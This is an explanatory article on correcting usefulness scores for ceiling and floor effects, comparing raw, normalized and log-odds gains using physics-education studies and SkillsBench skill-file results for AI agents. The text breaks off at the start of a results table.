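# Correcting recipient-based usefulness scores for ceiling and floor effects

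## Why the same help produces different scores for different receivers

Recipient-based scoring measures how useful a piece of help is by giving it to a person or machine and recording how much the recipient's performance improves. Education researchers have long judged courses this way, testing students before and after. AI developers now do much the same with skill files (folders of instructions a language model can consult while it works), reasoning traces (one model's written-out working, given to another) and scaffolds (software that runs a model's tools and manages its steps). Here, the artefact is the help being tested, and the receiver is the student or model that gets it.

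A usefulness score depends on who receives the help. In one experiment in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), six models got the same skill file for spreadsheet work, and their gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. Some of that spread may be real, since some receivers have more use for a given file than others, but some may come from the scale. A receiver near the top of a test has little room to gain points (a ceiling effect), and one near the bottom may improve without its score rising (a floor effect).

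### The paired design

In the basic experiment, a receiver attempts the same tasks with and without the artefact, while everything else stays the same. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of skill files for software engineering, starts both attempts from identical copies of the computing environment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested skill files this way in *SkillsBench*, and argue that the design would work equally well for memory stores, retrieval systems and scaffolds.

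Without the unassisted attempt, the receiver's strength would outweigh the effect of the help, since a strong model with a worthless skill file will usually outscore a weak model with an excellent one. Pairing the two attempts works better for models than for students, because a model can begin the assisted attempt with no memory of the unassisted one. A student who takes the same test before and after a term of teaching is some months older the second time and has already seen the questions, so the gain reflects more than the teaching.

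### From two pass rates to one score

The baseline score, p0, is the share of tasks that the receiver passes without the artefact. The assisted score, p1, is the share it passes with the artefact. The obvious measure of usefulness is the raw gain, in percentage points:

raw gain = p1 − p0

The share of the test that the receiver does not yet pass, 1 − p0, is its headroom, and no raw gain can exceed it. Normalized gain divides by that limit:

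g = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

The measure, g, comes from physics teaching. *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* (Hake, 2001) gives the example of a class that moves from 44% to 63%. It gained 19 of a possible 56 points, so g is 0.34. This is a net figure, because an artefact can also turn passes into failures.

The log-odds gain is calculated from the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A receiver that passes 80% of its tasks has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero at a pass rate of 50%.

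log-odds gain = ln[p1/(1 − p1)] − ln[p0/(1 − p0)]

Now suppose that three receivers each gain exactly ten points.

| Baseline → assisted | Raw gain | Normalized gain (g) | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | +10 points | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 45% → 55% | +10 points | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 85% → 95% | +10 points | 0.67 | 1.21 |

The help produced the same raw gain for all three receivers. Its normalized gain was six times as large for the strongest receiver as for the weakest, and its log-odds gain was smallest for the receiver in the middle. The last two columns differ because log-odds stretch the scale at both ends, while normalized gain stretches it only at the top. A move from 80% to 90% adds 0.81 logits, as does a move from 10% to 20%, because both multiply the odds by 2.25. The normalized gains for these moves are 0.50 and 0.11, respectively.

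To be comparable across receivers, a score has to predict what the same artefact would do for somebody else, and the three scores give different predictions. Suppose an artefact lifts a middling receiver from 45% to 55%. If raw gain is constant, the same artefact should lift a receiver at 10% to 20% and one at 85% to 95%. A constant g implies 26% and 88%, and a constant log-odds gain implies 14% and 89%. An experiment with several receivers can prove these predictions wrong, so it can help show which column is right in a way that arithmetic can't.

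The two corrections nearly agree about the strong receiver and disagree badly about the weak one. A little algebra explains why:

log-odds gain = ln(p1/p0) − ln(1 − g)

For a strong receiver, p1/p0 is close to 1, so the term ln(p1/p0) is almost zero and the log-odds gain is little more than g on a stretched scale. For a weak receiver, that term makes up most of the total. Evidence for choosing between the two corrections must therefore come mostly from receivers that start low. It is also unclear whether the top of the scale needs so much stretching. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) objects that g is based on the assumption that gains are harder for high starters, and that it appears to overcorrect.

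Both formulas have problems with extreme scores. Normalized gain is undefined for a receiver with a perfect baseline, and *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) warns that it can become hugely negative for one that starts just below a perfect score and then does worse. A fall from 95% to 85% gives a g of −2, while a rise from 85% to 95% gives only +0.67. Log-odds gains treat the two moves alike (−1.21 and +1.21) but become infinite when one of the two scores is 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add half a pass and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends heavily on the number of attempts. Three passes out of three give 1.95 logits, and thirty out of thirty give 4.11.

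### Ability, difficulty and the artefact's effect

All the scores so far lump easy and hard tasks together. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that nearly all AI evaluations do this, and that averaging amounts to an unstated assumption that every question is equally informative. Item response models, which come from the psychology of testing, work one item at a time instead. With a term added for the artefact, the simplest version is

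P(pass) = σ(θ + δ − β)

Here P(pass) is the chance that a given receiver passes a given item, θ (theta) is the receiver's ability, and β (beta) is the item's difficulty. δ (delta) is the artefact effect, the amount the artefact adds to the log-odds of passing. In the unassisted attempt δ is zero, and the formula reduces to the Rasch model. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability plus the artefact effect equals difficulty, the receiver has an even chance of passing.

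If every item were equally hard, δ would equal the log-odds gain. Real tests mix difficulties, so the log-odds gain calculated from overall pass rates is smaller than δ. For example, if a receiver of ability 0 takes a test in which half the items have difficulty −2 and half +2, an artefact with δ = 1 raises its pass rate from 50% to 61%, a log-odds gain of only 0.45. The artefact adds a full logit on every item, but every item is either easy or hard for this receiver, so the extra logit raises the pass rate less than it would on items of difficulty 0. Estimating δ from real data requires fitting a statistical model to results from many items, which introduces further assumptions.

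The strongest of these assumptions is that δ has no subscript, meaning that the artefact adds the same amount for every receiver on every item. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) relaxes the assumption for items by giving each item on a symptom scale its own deviation from the drug's average effect. A skill file's effect could easily vary by item too. If a file helps only with hard items, it will do little for a receiver too weak to pass them even with help, and more for a stronger one. Its value would then seem to depend on the receiver, even though the variation in δ is between items.

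### Two kinds of ceiling and two kinds of floor

A receiver near the top of the scale can show no gain for two reasons. The first is that the test may not have hard enough items. A pupil who scores 98% on an arithmetic test may learn a great deal from an algebra course and still score 98%. This is a test-side ceiling, and harder items would reveal the gain. The second is that the receiver may already know everything the artefact contains, so there is no gain for harder items to reveal. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), the paper that introduced the SkillAudit evaluation framework, describes this receiver-side ceiling when it notes that a stronger model may already include what a skill file offers.

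A receiver-side ceiling can occur well below a 100% pass rate. For example, a model might pass 60% of its tasks, already know everything in a skill file, and fail the other 40% for reasons the file doesn't address. Its gain is zero, and dividing by the headroom correctly leaves the score at zero, because only a test-side ceiling hides any of the file's usefulness. When a model has a high baseline and a small gain, either ceiling could be the explanation, and the formulas can't distinguish between them.

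Floors divide the same way. On the test side, the score may be too coarse to register progress. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three attempts at one task that met three, five and nine of its nine listed requirements. All three counted as failures, the last because the official check rejected the saved file. Finer scoring can also reveal losses. Among 879 matched pairs of attempts in which the skill file left the pass-or-fail result unchanged, partial credit rose by more than a tenth of the scale in 20.9% and fell by more than a tenth in 18.7%.

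A receiver may be too weak to use the help, either because it can't follow the instructions or because it follows them and then fails at a later step. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which weaker models are less able to turn guidance into full passes. Easier items might show some benefit to such a receiver. If they don't, its zero score reflects the receiver's weakness and is very little evidence about the artefact.

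Multiple-choice tests add a chance floor. With four options per question, pure guessing earns about 25%, so a baseline of 25% may mean no knowledge. Suppose a receiver knows 10% of the answers without help and 20% with it, and guesses the rest, so it scores 32.5% and 40%. Guessing shrinks the raw gain from 10 points to 7.5 and the log-odds gain from 0.81 to 0.33. Normalized gain, g, stays at 0.11 because guessing shrinks the gain and the headroom in the same proportion. This favours normalized gain, provided that receivers guess evenly when they don't know. Item response models can also handle the problem, with an extra term that keeps the chance of passing from falling below the guessing rate.

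An observed score of 0% or 100% is also weak evidence of a floor or a ceiling when it comes from only a few attempts. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyses SkillsBench data covering 1,421 pairings of one AI system with one task, each with at most three attempts per condition. In 823 pairings the system failed every unassisted attempt, so its score could not fall, and in 259 it passed every one, so its score could not rise. But a system with a true pass rate of 70% will pass three attempts out of three about a third of the time. The same noise produces false gains. A system that truly passes half the time, with or without the artefact, will fail all three unassisted attempts in one case out of eight, and in those cases it will appear, on average, to gain 50 percentage points. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes systems with low unassisted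 scores appear to benefit more, and none of the formulas above removes it.

### When is a score comparable?

Asking how much a receiver benefited is different from asking how good the artefact is, and much of the disagreement over corrections comes from confusing the two questions. A developer deciding whether to install a skill file for one model needs to know how much that model benefits. Raw gain is about right for this and needs no correction, because a file is of little use to a model that already passes nearly everything. Someone rating a thousand skill files for users with many different models needs a score for the file itself, but every measured gain also depends on the model. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) makes the same point about classrooms, where gains always combine the students' ability with the effectiveness of the teaching.

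A strong standard for the second question is that an artefact should get the same score from every receiver, apart from sampling error. The idea goes back to the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, required that a comparison of two stimuli, such as two test questions, should not depend on which individuals the experimenter used to make it. The artefact fits this scheme neatly. In the equation above, an item attempted with help is just an easier item, of difficulty β − δ, so the artefact effect is the difference between two stimuli, and the receiver's ability cancels out. Whether real receivers behave like that is another matter. (Sameness alone isn't enough, either: a score that gave every artefact a zero would pass.)

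The weak standard requires only that receivers rank artefacts alike. If one receiver gains more from file A than from file B, the others should too, whatever the size of their gains. This closely resembles a condition in test theory that *Do items order?* (2020) calls invariant item ordering, under which an item that is harder than another for one person is harder for everyone. The Rasch model implies this condition. Any score that meets the strong standard also meets the weak one, but receivers can produce the same ranking even if their scores differ for every artefact.

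Rankings also stay the same when the scale changes, but differences in size may not. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls further in one condition than in another, and asked whether people really forget faster in that condition. The answer depends on how memory quality translates into the chance of recall. The difference remains under some plausible curves, disappears under another, and reverses under yet another. Only a crossover, where the order of the conditions flips, remains under every curve that always rises. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, suspected that experimental psychologists had largely forgotten this point.

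When one receiver tries several artefacts on the same tasks, its baseline is the same each time, so raw gain, normalized gain and log-odds gain all rise with p1 and must rank the artefacts in the same order. If two receivers disagree about which artefact is better, switching between these formulas therefore won't resolve the disagreement. The formulas can produce different rankings when each artefact comes with its own tasks, as skill files often do. If file A takes a receiver from 10% to 25% on one set of tasks and file B takes it from 80% to 90% on another, A has the higher raw gain (15 percentage points against 10) and log-odds gain (1.10 against 0.81), but B has the higher normalized gain (0.50 against 0.17).

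## Normalized gain in physics teaching: Hake's survey and the dispute over starting level

The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues used the formula for normalized gain in 1949 and, according to *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement*, called it the "effectiveness index". It became the usual way to score physics courses only after 1998, when Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, published a survey of mechanics teaching. In that survey, normalized gain (g) differed greatly between teaching styles but hardly varied with how much students knew beforehand, which is close to what a score needs for comparing groups that start at different levels. Researchers still disagree about whether the result holds outside Hake's data.

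### The survey of 62 courses

Starting in 1992, Hake asked physics instructors for their classes' pretest and posttest scores on the Mechanics Diagnostic or its successor, the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). Both are multiple-choice tests of whether students understand Newton's account of force and motion. In a typical question, somebody lifts a brick at constant speed, and the student must compare the upward force of the hand with the brick's weight. The two are equal, but one wrong option fits the common belief that anything moving must have a net force on it.

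The replies covered 62 courses and 6,542 students in high schools, colleges and universities. In the 14 traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, followed step-by-step instructions in the lab and solved standard problems in exams. In the other 48, which Hake called interactive, they did hands-on work and got immediate feedback by discussing it with classmates or instructors. The average g was 0.23 in the traditional courses and 0.48 in the interactive ones. No course exceeded 0.69, and seven of the interactive courses did about as poorly as the traditional ones.

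Across all 62 courses, the correlation between g and the average pretest score was +0.02. Raw gain tended to be smaller where students started higher, so it would have made teachers of well-prepared students look worse. Hake concluded that g could be used to compare courses whose students started at very different levels, and physicists largely agreed. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, call g the standard measure for tests of this kind, and SkillsBench has since applied it to AI agents.

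The evidence is weaker than the correlation of 0.02 suggests. With 62 courses, sampling error alone means the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.23 and +0.27. Instructors also chose whether to send in their results, and Hake acknowledged that those with high gains were more likely to do so. A more serious problem for comparing g across classes is that each class took only one course, so the survey can't show directly that the same course would produce the same g in a weak class and a strong one. That follows only if weak and strong classes were taught equally well.

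### What would keep g constant?

A pretest and a posttest don't measure what happens between them, but researchers can model it by making assumptions about how people learn. Pritchard, Lee and Bao (2008) used such assumptions to try to explain Hake's result in *Mathematical learning models that depend on prior knowledge and instructional strategies*.

Suppose that teaching is a stream of small pieces of knowledge, spread evenly over the subject, and that each piece has the same chance of sticking. Students can only learn what they don't already know, so they learn at a rate proportional to the share still unknown. If p is a student's score (as a fraction) and t is the amount of teaching so far,

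dp/dt = a(1 − p)

where a measures how readily the teaching sticks. The unknown share then shrinks exponentially. After a total amount of teaching T,

1 − p1 = (1 − p0)e^(−aT)

and so

g = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1 − e^(−aT)

Students with the same a who receive the same teaching have the same g, whether they began at 10% or 80%. Each learns to answer the same share of the questions they first got wrong. Pritchard and colleagues call this the pure memory model.

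Now suppose instead that students can learn something new only by connecting it with something they already know. The rate of learning then depends on the known share as well as the unknown share:

dp/dt = c·p(1 − p)

This is the equation for logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) turns the left side into the rate of change of the log-odds:

d/dt ln[p/(1 − p)] = c

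The log-odds gain is therefore cT, again whatever the starting score. Pritchard and colleagues give the example of students who learn only by talking in random pairs, where a student learns an answer only if the partner knows it. Progress then depends on the number of pairs in which exactly one student knows the answer, and that number is proportional to p(1 − p).

A perfect tutor would instead produce a constant raw gain. The tutor knows exactly what the student is missing and teaches only that, so the student learns at a constant rate until nothing is left to learn.

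So each of the three scores is right for some kind of learning. The table applies each rule to a course that raises a middling class from 50% to 70%.

| Rate of learning | What stays constant | Class starting at 20% | Class starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to what is unknown | g = 0.40 | 52% | 88% |
| Proportional to known × unknown | log-odds gain = 0.85 | 37% | 90% |
| Constant | raw gain = 20 points | 40% | 100% |

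Real classes seem to follow a mix of these rules. Pritchard and colleagues fitted a combined model with a "connectedness" parameter, which is 0 for pure memory and 1 for fully connected learning. For two large mechanics classes at MIT, the parameter was near 0 or slightly below, so g was roughly constant. At the University of Minnesota it was 0.45, about halfway between constant g and a constant log-odds gain. Their explanation is that MIT taught with questions much like those on the test, so students could rely on memory, while Minnesota's students solved longer problems in groups and had to transfer what they learned. That may be right, but the two universities also had different students and used different tests.

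*Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement*, which Bao also worked on, offers a rival explanation. It compares classes that took the FCI. Among honours students, raw gain fell in a straight line as the pretest score rose, as constant g requires. In an ordinary class of about 1,500, the line bent downwards at the low end, because students who started low closed less of their gap to a perfect score. The paper suggests that strong students can discard misconceptions easily, while weak students' misconceptions interfere with new knowledge. On this account, which formula fits depends on who is learning, so a single correction for receivers of every strength would be hard to justify.

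### Does g rise with the starting score?

In 2005 Coletta and Phillips reported that, among 38 interactive classes with 2,948 students, those with higher average pretest scores also had higher normalized gain (g). They found the same pattern among individual students at three of four universities, the exception being Harvard.

Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues (2016) tested the claim on a much larger collection in *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics*. They quote the correlation across the 38 classes as 0.63. Their own data came from 72 publications, covering about 600 classes and 45,000 students, with results on the FCI or a similar test, the FMCE. After allowing for the test and the teaching method, they found no correlation between a class's average pretest score and its g (p = 0.47). That p-value implies a small correlation, about 0.05 if 200 independent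 classes supplied pretest averages and less if more did.

The correlation of 0.63 came from 38 classes at only seven institutions, and 31 of those classes came from just four. If each institution counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, and a few differences between universities could produce a correlation of that size. Von Korff and colleagues found almost no correlation across several hundred classes. Their collection contains only published results, and where a paper gave one average for several classes, they entered it for each of them, but it is still the better evidence about classes in general. It also showed wide variation in g among traditional courses, so the narrow spread among Hake's fourteen traditional courses looks partly like luck.

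None of this settles what happens among students within a class, where correlations at the three universities were between 0.15 and 0.33. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* offers a plausible reason why students and classes should differ. A pretest score reflects both how well someone learns and what that person has already studied. A school leaver who studied physics will score higher on a physics pretest than an equally able one who studied chemistry, but there is no reason for either to learn faster at university. Across many different institutions, pretest scores differ mainly because of earlier study, so they correlate only weakly with g. In a group whose members have all studied the same things, pretest scores differ mostly because of ability, which also raises g.

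A language model's high baseline is harder to interpret, because the model may be generally capable or its training may have happened to cover the test's subject. If the paper is right, the relationship between baseline and g could differ between these two cases.

### Cohen's d as a replacement

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, went further than earlier critics and recommended that researchers stop using g altogether. Their data came from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Across those courses, g had a correlation of 0.43 with the average pretest score. Their preferred alternative, Cohen's d, had one of only −0.11. This is the usual measure of effect size in the social sciences, and it divides the raw gain by the spread of the students' scores:

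d = (mean posttest − mean pretest) / standard deviation

Nissen and colleagues also compared men and women in 43 courses. Men had the higher pretest average in 41 of them. Measured by g, men learned more than women in 33 courses, but measured by d, they learned more in only 22 or 23 (the paper gives both figures). Nissen and colleagues concluded that g is biased towards groups that start high and exaggerates inequity.

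Nissen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between raw gain and average pretest score. Well-prepared classes gained about as many points as the rest, so dividing by their smaller headroom gave them higher g. In Hake's survey, raw gain fell as pretest scores rose, and the same division removed the correlation. The two data sets therefore differ in how raw gain varies with starting level, and that difference carries over into g. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Nissen and colleagues pooled nine of them, so a high pretest average could mean either an easy test or a well-prepared class.

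Comparing men and women raises the same problem. If women go from 30% to 50% and men from 40% to 60%, both gain 20 points, but g is 0.29 for the women and 0.33 for the men. Whether the men learned more depends on whether points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, which can't be determined by counting courses.

Nissen and colleagues see little reason to expect that students who start with high scores will find it harder to improve, because prior achievement is one of the best-established predictors of later achievement. But this argument undermines their own test. If better-prepared students do learn more, an accurate measure of learning should correlate with the pretest score, so the absence of a correlation is not evidence in favor of d.

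Dividing by the spread also causes a problem, which Hake had raised in 2001. Suppose the average scores of two classes both rise from 40% to 55%, so g is 0.25 for each. If the standard deviation is 10 points in the first class and 20 in the second, d is 1.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The second course's d is half as large only because its students' scores vary more. A single AI model has no class, so an evaluator would have to use the spread across tasks or repeated runs instead, and each choice would give a different d.

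Even for classes, "Cohen's d" can refer to several quantities. In *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research*, Bähni (2025) complains that researchers use the name however they calculated the effect size. Some divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the scores, and others divide it by the standard deviation of the individual gains. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on both tests and the two tests correlate at 0.8, an average gain of 10 points is a d of 0.50 by the first method and 0.79 by the second.

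### The hidden-variable defence

Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, accepted that g can correlate with the pretest score but denied that this shows bias. They argued that the pretest score itself does not affect g, and that scientific reasoning ability raises both, because students who reason well arrive knowing more physics and also learn more from the course.

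The learning models show that g could correlate with the pretest score without depending on it. In one version of the connected model, knowledge from outside the test's subject helps students learn, and the course doesn't change that knowledge. Students then learn at a rate proportional to the share of the material they don't yet know multiplied by their fixed outside knowledge, so g depends on the outside knowledge and not on the pretest score. If outside knowledge is correlated with the pretest score, g will be too.

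Some evidence supports the idea that reasoning ability explains the link between g and the pretest score. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* cites a correlation of 0.51, among 65 students, between g on the FCI and scores on Lawson's test of scientific reasoning. The correlation between g and scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, was 0.57 at one high school and 0.46 at one university. But reasoning can explain the whole link only if it correlates strongly enough with both g and the pretest score. If reasoning correlates with g at 0.51, it would also need to correlate with the pretest score at about 0.65 to explain the link at the university where it was strongest (0.33), but only at about 0.3 where the link was 0.15. The explanation is therefore easy to believe for the weaker links, but less so for the strongest.

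If this defence is entirely correct, the formula doesn't distort the scores, but g still isn't comparable across receivers. The same course would get a higher g from a class of good reasoners than from a class of poor ones, because reasoning ability belongs to the student. The defence therefore answers the concern that high starters have an unfair arithmetical advantage, but anyone scoring a course, or a skill file, with whatever receiver is at hand would still need to measure the receiver's reasoning ability and adjust for it.

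### Noise in the pretest

Luck on the pretest pushes the correlation the other way. A student who truly knows half the material before a course and 70% afterwards has a g of 0.40. If lucky guesses raise the pretest score to 60%, g falls to 0.25. If bad luck lowers it to 40%, g rises to 0.50. Lucky guesses reduce g because they take ten points off both the gain (20 points) and the headroom (50 points), and ten points is a larger proportion of the gain.

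The economist William Becker raised a version of this objection to Hake's survey. He observed that, for any fixed posttest score, g must fall as the pretest score rises, and he warned of regression to the mean. Hake replied that posttest scores aren't fixed, because students who start higher usually finish higher. Hake's reply holds for the part of the pretest score that reflects real knowledge, which carries over to the posttest, but Becker's objection holds for the part due to luck, which doesn't.

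This matters less when scores are averaged over many students. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* estimates that a random error of ten points in each student's pretest score would shift the correlation between pretest score and g by about −0.2 in a typical class. Averaged over 100 students, independent errors of that size shrink to one point. Becker's objection therefore does little to weaken Hake's class-level result, but it does apply to results for individual students. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024) likewise interprets g as a measure of learning rate and stresses the value of working with groups. Because random pretest error can only lower the correlation, the positive correlations among individual students would have been larger without it.

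Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, gives an exact condition for g to be independent of the starting score. If every student closes the same share g of the gap, then

p1 = p0 + g(1 − p0) = g + (1 − g)p0

This is a straight line with slope 1 − g. So if posttest scores depend linearly on pretest scores, g is the same at every starting score only when the slope equals 1 minus the class's g. If the line is steeper, g rises with the starting score, and if it is flatter, g falls.

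Zu tried this on 135 future elementary school teachers who spent seven weeks studying electric circuits. On a 29-question test, their average rose from 7.03 to 9.62, for a g of 0.12. If g were the same at every starting score, the slope of final score against starting score would have been 0.88, but it was 0.29. On the fitted line, the expected g was 0.17 for a student who started with 5 right answers and 0.03 for one who started with 10.

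The pretest scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 questions. Luck alone would have produced about 2.3 if every student had had the same 24% chance of answering each question correctly. Many of the apparently better students may just have guessed well, in which case their later scores were bound to look disappointing. Those scores therefore do not establish that the course did little for the better students.

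### Averages, losses and guesses

A single g for a class can come from applying the formula to the class averages or from calculating each student's g and averaging those. The results can differ a lot. Suppose that in a class of two, one student goes from 20% to 60% and the other from 90% to 85%. Their individual gains are +0.50 and −0.50, which average to zero. But the class average rises from 55% to 72.5%, which gives a g of 0.39.

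Calculating g from class averages weights each student's g by that student's headroom, so the students who start lowest count most. In *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, Bao (2006) found that one real class of 105 students had a g of 0.435 when calculated from the class averages and 0.364 when calculated as the mean of the individual gains. In simulated classes of 100 students whose averages always gave a g of 0.33, the mean of the individual gains ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, depending on which students had improved. It was lowest when the weak students overtook the strong. The two methods agree closely for most large classes, but an evaluator with six AI models can't assume they will, and should at least report which method was used.

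The gap between the methods comes largely from the hugely negative g of students who start near the top and do worse the second time. Nissen and colleagues mention values as low as about −32, which is what a student would get by answering 32 of 33 questions correctly and then none. Marx and Cummings proposed "normalized change" to prevent this. It leaves gains as they are but divides each loss by the pretest score, the most the student could have lost:

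c = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) for a gain, and c = (p1 − p0)/p0 for a loss

Normalized change always lies between −1 and +1, but it replaces one distortion with another by making noise look like progress for strong receivers and harm for weak ones. Suppose two students' knowledge stays at 90%, but one's score rises from 85% to 95% while the other's falls from 95% to 85%. Their normalized changes are +0.67 and −0.11, which average +0.28 even though neither student learned anything. Ordinary g would average −0.67. If the two scores instead move between 5% and 15%, the rise gives +0.11 and the fall gives −0.67, for an average of −0.28.

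Small headrooms are also the source of a dispute about whether to average g at all. Burkholder and colleagues argued that the gains of different classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, a curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Coletta (2023), in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*, disagreed. The mean of g always exists, because a test has a limited number of questions and a class that starts below a perfect score can't have an infinitely negative gain. A few huge values can still dominate the average, but only when headroom is close to zero, which is rare for a physics class and common for a strong AI model on an old benchmark.

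Guessing causes a different problem. PhysPort's *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* advises that any inflation from guessing cancels out when instructors look at differences between scores. This is only partly true, because guessing at random shrinks raw gains and log-odds gains, and only g escapes. To repair the other two, an evaluator can first convert each score into k, the share of answers that the student really knows:

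k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the score and c is the chance of guessing correctly.

All of this assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, but the wrong options on concept tests are attractive because, according to PhysPort, they come from students' own thinking. A student who firmly believes that motion needs a net force will choose the matching wrong answer every time and score 0% on such questions, well below chance. If a course weakens that belief without replacing it, the student may start guessing and score 20%. The student then has a g of 0.20 but still can't answer the questions. The correction above makes this worse because it turns the pretest score into a negative share of knowledge.

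### Regression adjustment

*Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories* (2020) reports that physics education researchers have begun to borrow established methods from other fields. One of the most useful is regression adjustment, or analysis of covariance, which compares the posttest scores of groups taught differently, after adjusting for differences in their pretest scores.

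Comparing two students who started at different levels requires deciding how much higher the better starter should finish if the teaching was equally effective for both. For each extra point at the start, the expected difference at the end is one point under raw gain and 1 − g points under normalized gain, where g is the normalized gain. Regression adjustment estimates this figure from the data.

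A small trial in engineering education shows how much the answers can differ. In *Post-Lecture Interactive Environments for Conceptual Learning*, Akter, Rakib and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 undergraduates to three groups of eight. All the students took a ten-question quiz and attended a lecture on how beams bend. One group then went straight on to a second quiz. The other two practised first, one with a real beam, weights and scales, and the other with a mixed-reality version of the beam.

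| Group | First quiz | Second quiz | Adjusted second quiz | Mean of individual g | g from group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reality | 6.12 | 8.12 | 8.27 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Physical beam | 6.88 | 8.12 | 7.95 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Lecture only | 6.38 | 6.00 | 6.04 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

After adjustment, the mixed-reality group was a third of a question ahead of the physical-beam group, a difference far too small to be meaningful with eight students in each. By the average of the individual gains, mixed reality was more than three times as effective. Akter and colleagues put this down to the physical-beam group's higher starting score, which left it less room to improve. But that explains only a small part of the gap, because the gains calculated from the group averages also reflect the starting scores, and they are 0.52 and 0.40.

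Most of the rest comes from the order of averaging. A student who fell from 9 right answers to 7 would have a g of −2. If the other seven students in the physical-beam group had averaged 0.47, that one student would have pulled the group's mean down to 0.16, which could make the teaching method look almost ineffective. The individual gains in this group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Akter and colleagues sensibly treated g as descriptive and based their conclusions on the adjusted scores.

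The adjustment also helped because the two quizzes contained different questions. The lecture-only group did slightly worse on the second quiz, which may have been harder. A harder second quiz lowers every group's g, but it has much less effect on a comparison between groups that all took the same two quizzes.

Regression adjustment also has weaknesses. The standard version assumes the same slope in every group, and in this trial the test for unequal slopes narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055). Noise in the pretest also flattens the estimated slope, which can bias comparisons between groups that weren't randomly assigned. Suppose two groups truly know 40% and 60% of the material, neither learns anything, and noise reduces the slope from 1 to 0.8. The adjustment then removes only 16 of the 20 points between them, so the stronger group appears to have gained 4 points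 more than the weaker one. Finally, an adjusted score such as 8.27 can be compared only with scores from the same experiment, so rating a thousand skill files this way would require many of them to share the same tasks and receivers.

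## SkillsBench: the same skill files given to eighteen AI agents

Each class in Hake's survey took only one course, so the survey could not show how the same teaching affected weak and strong students. SkillsBench comes much closer to showing this, because it gives the same skill files to eighteen AI agents on the same tasks. We can therefore check whether any of the three scores stays constant across agents, and none does. The gains vary about as much after correction as before, although the correction changes which agents seem to have benefited most.

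### The experiment

The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as software engineering, finance and natural science. An agent reads an instruction, works in an isolated computing environment and leaves its results in files, which a script checks. In one task, the agent calculates how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. In another, it works out from official filings what hedge funds have been buying and selling. Each task comes with one to seven skill files.

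The receivers are 18 combinations of a language model and a harness, which is SkillsBench's word for a scaffold. Fifteen use OpenHands, an open-source harness. The other three pair models with their developers' own harnesses: Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google). Every agent attempts every task three times without the skill files and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 attempts. Li and colleagues average the three results for each task, then average across tasks. About 5% of attempts earned partial credit, so the "pass rates" are, strictly speaking, average scores.

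With the skill files, the mean score rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every agent improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, and the mean normalized gain (g) was 0.255. Calculating g from the two mean scores instead gives 0.251, so the order of averaging hardly matters here.

### Why the benchmark reports g

Li and colleagues took g from Hake to compare improvements across agents that started at different levels. In early 2026, they warned in the first version of their paper that a model going from 90% to 95% has the same g as one going from 10% to 55%, because both close half the gap to a perfect score. They attributed the first gain to a ceiling effect and the second to genuine help. They advised reading g alongside the raw gain and treating a high g with a small raw gain as a sign of a ceiling. Log-odds gains do separate the two cases, at 0.75 and 2.40 logits. The paper still reports both g and raw gain,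 but the benchmark's release page, BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, uses raw gain as its headline figure.

The warning applies to almost none of the agents in the current results, because no agent scored above 67.3% even with the skill files. Headroom ranges from 48.5 points for the strongest agent to 84 for the weakest. Dividing by headroom can raise one agent's score relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.7, which is modest but enough to change their ranking.

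### The results on three scales

The table lists the agents in order of raw gain, with their ranks on each scale in brackets. The first two columns of scores come from Li and colleagues, and the log-odds gains are calculated from their pass rates. Agents without a named harness used OpenHands.

| Agent | Baseline → assisted | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
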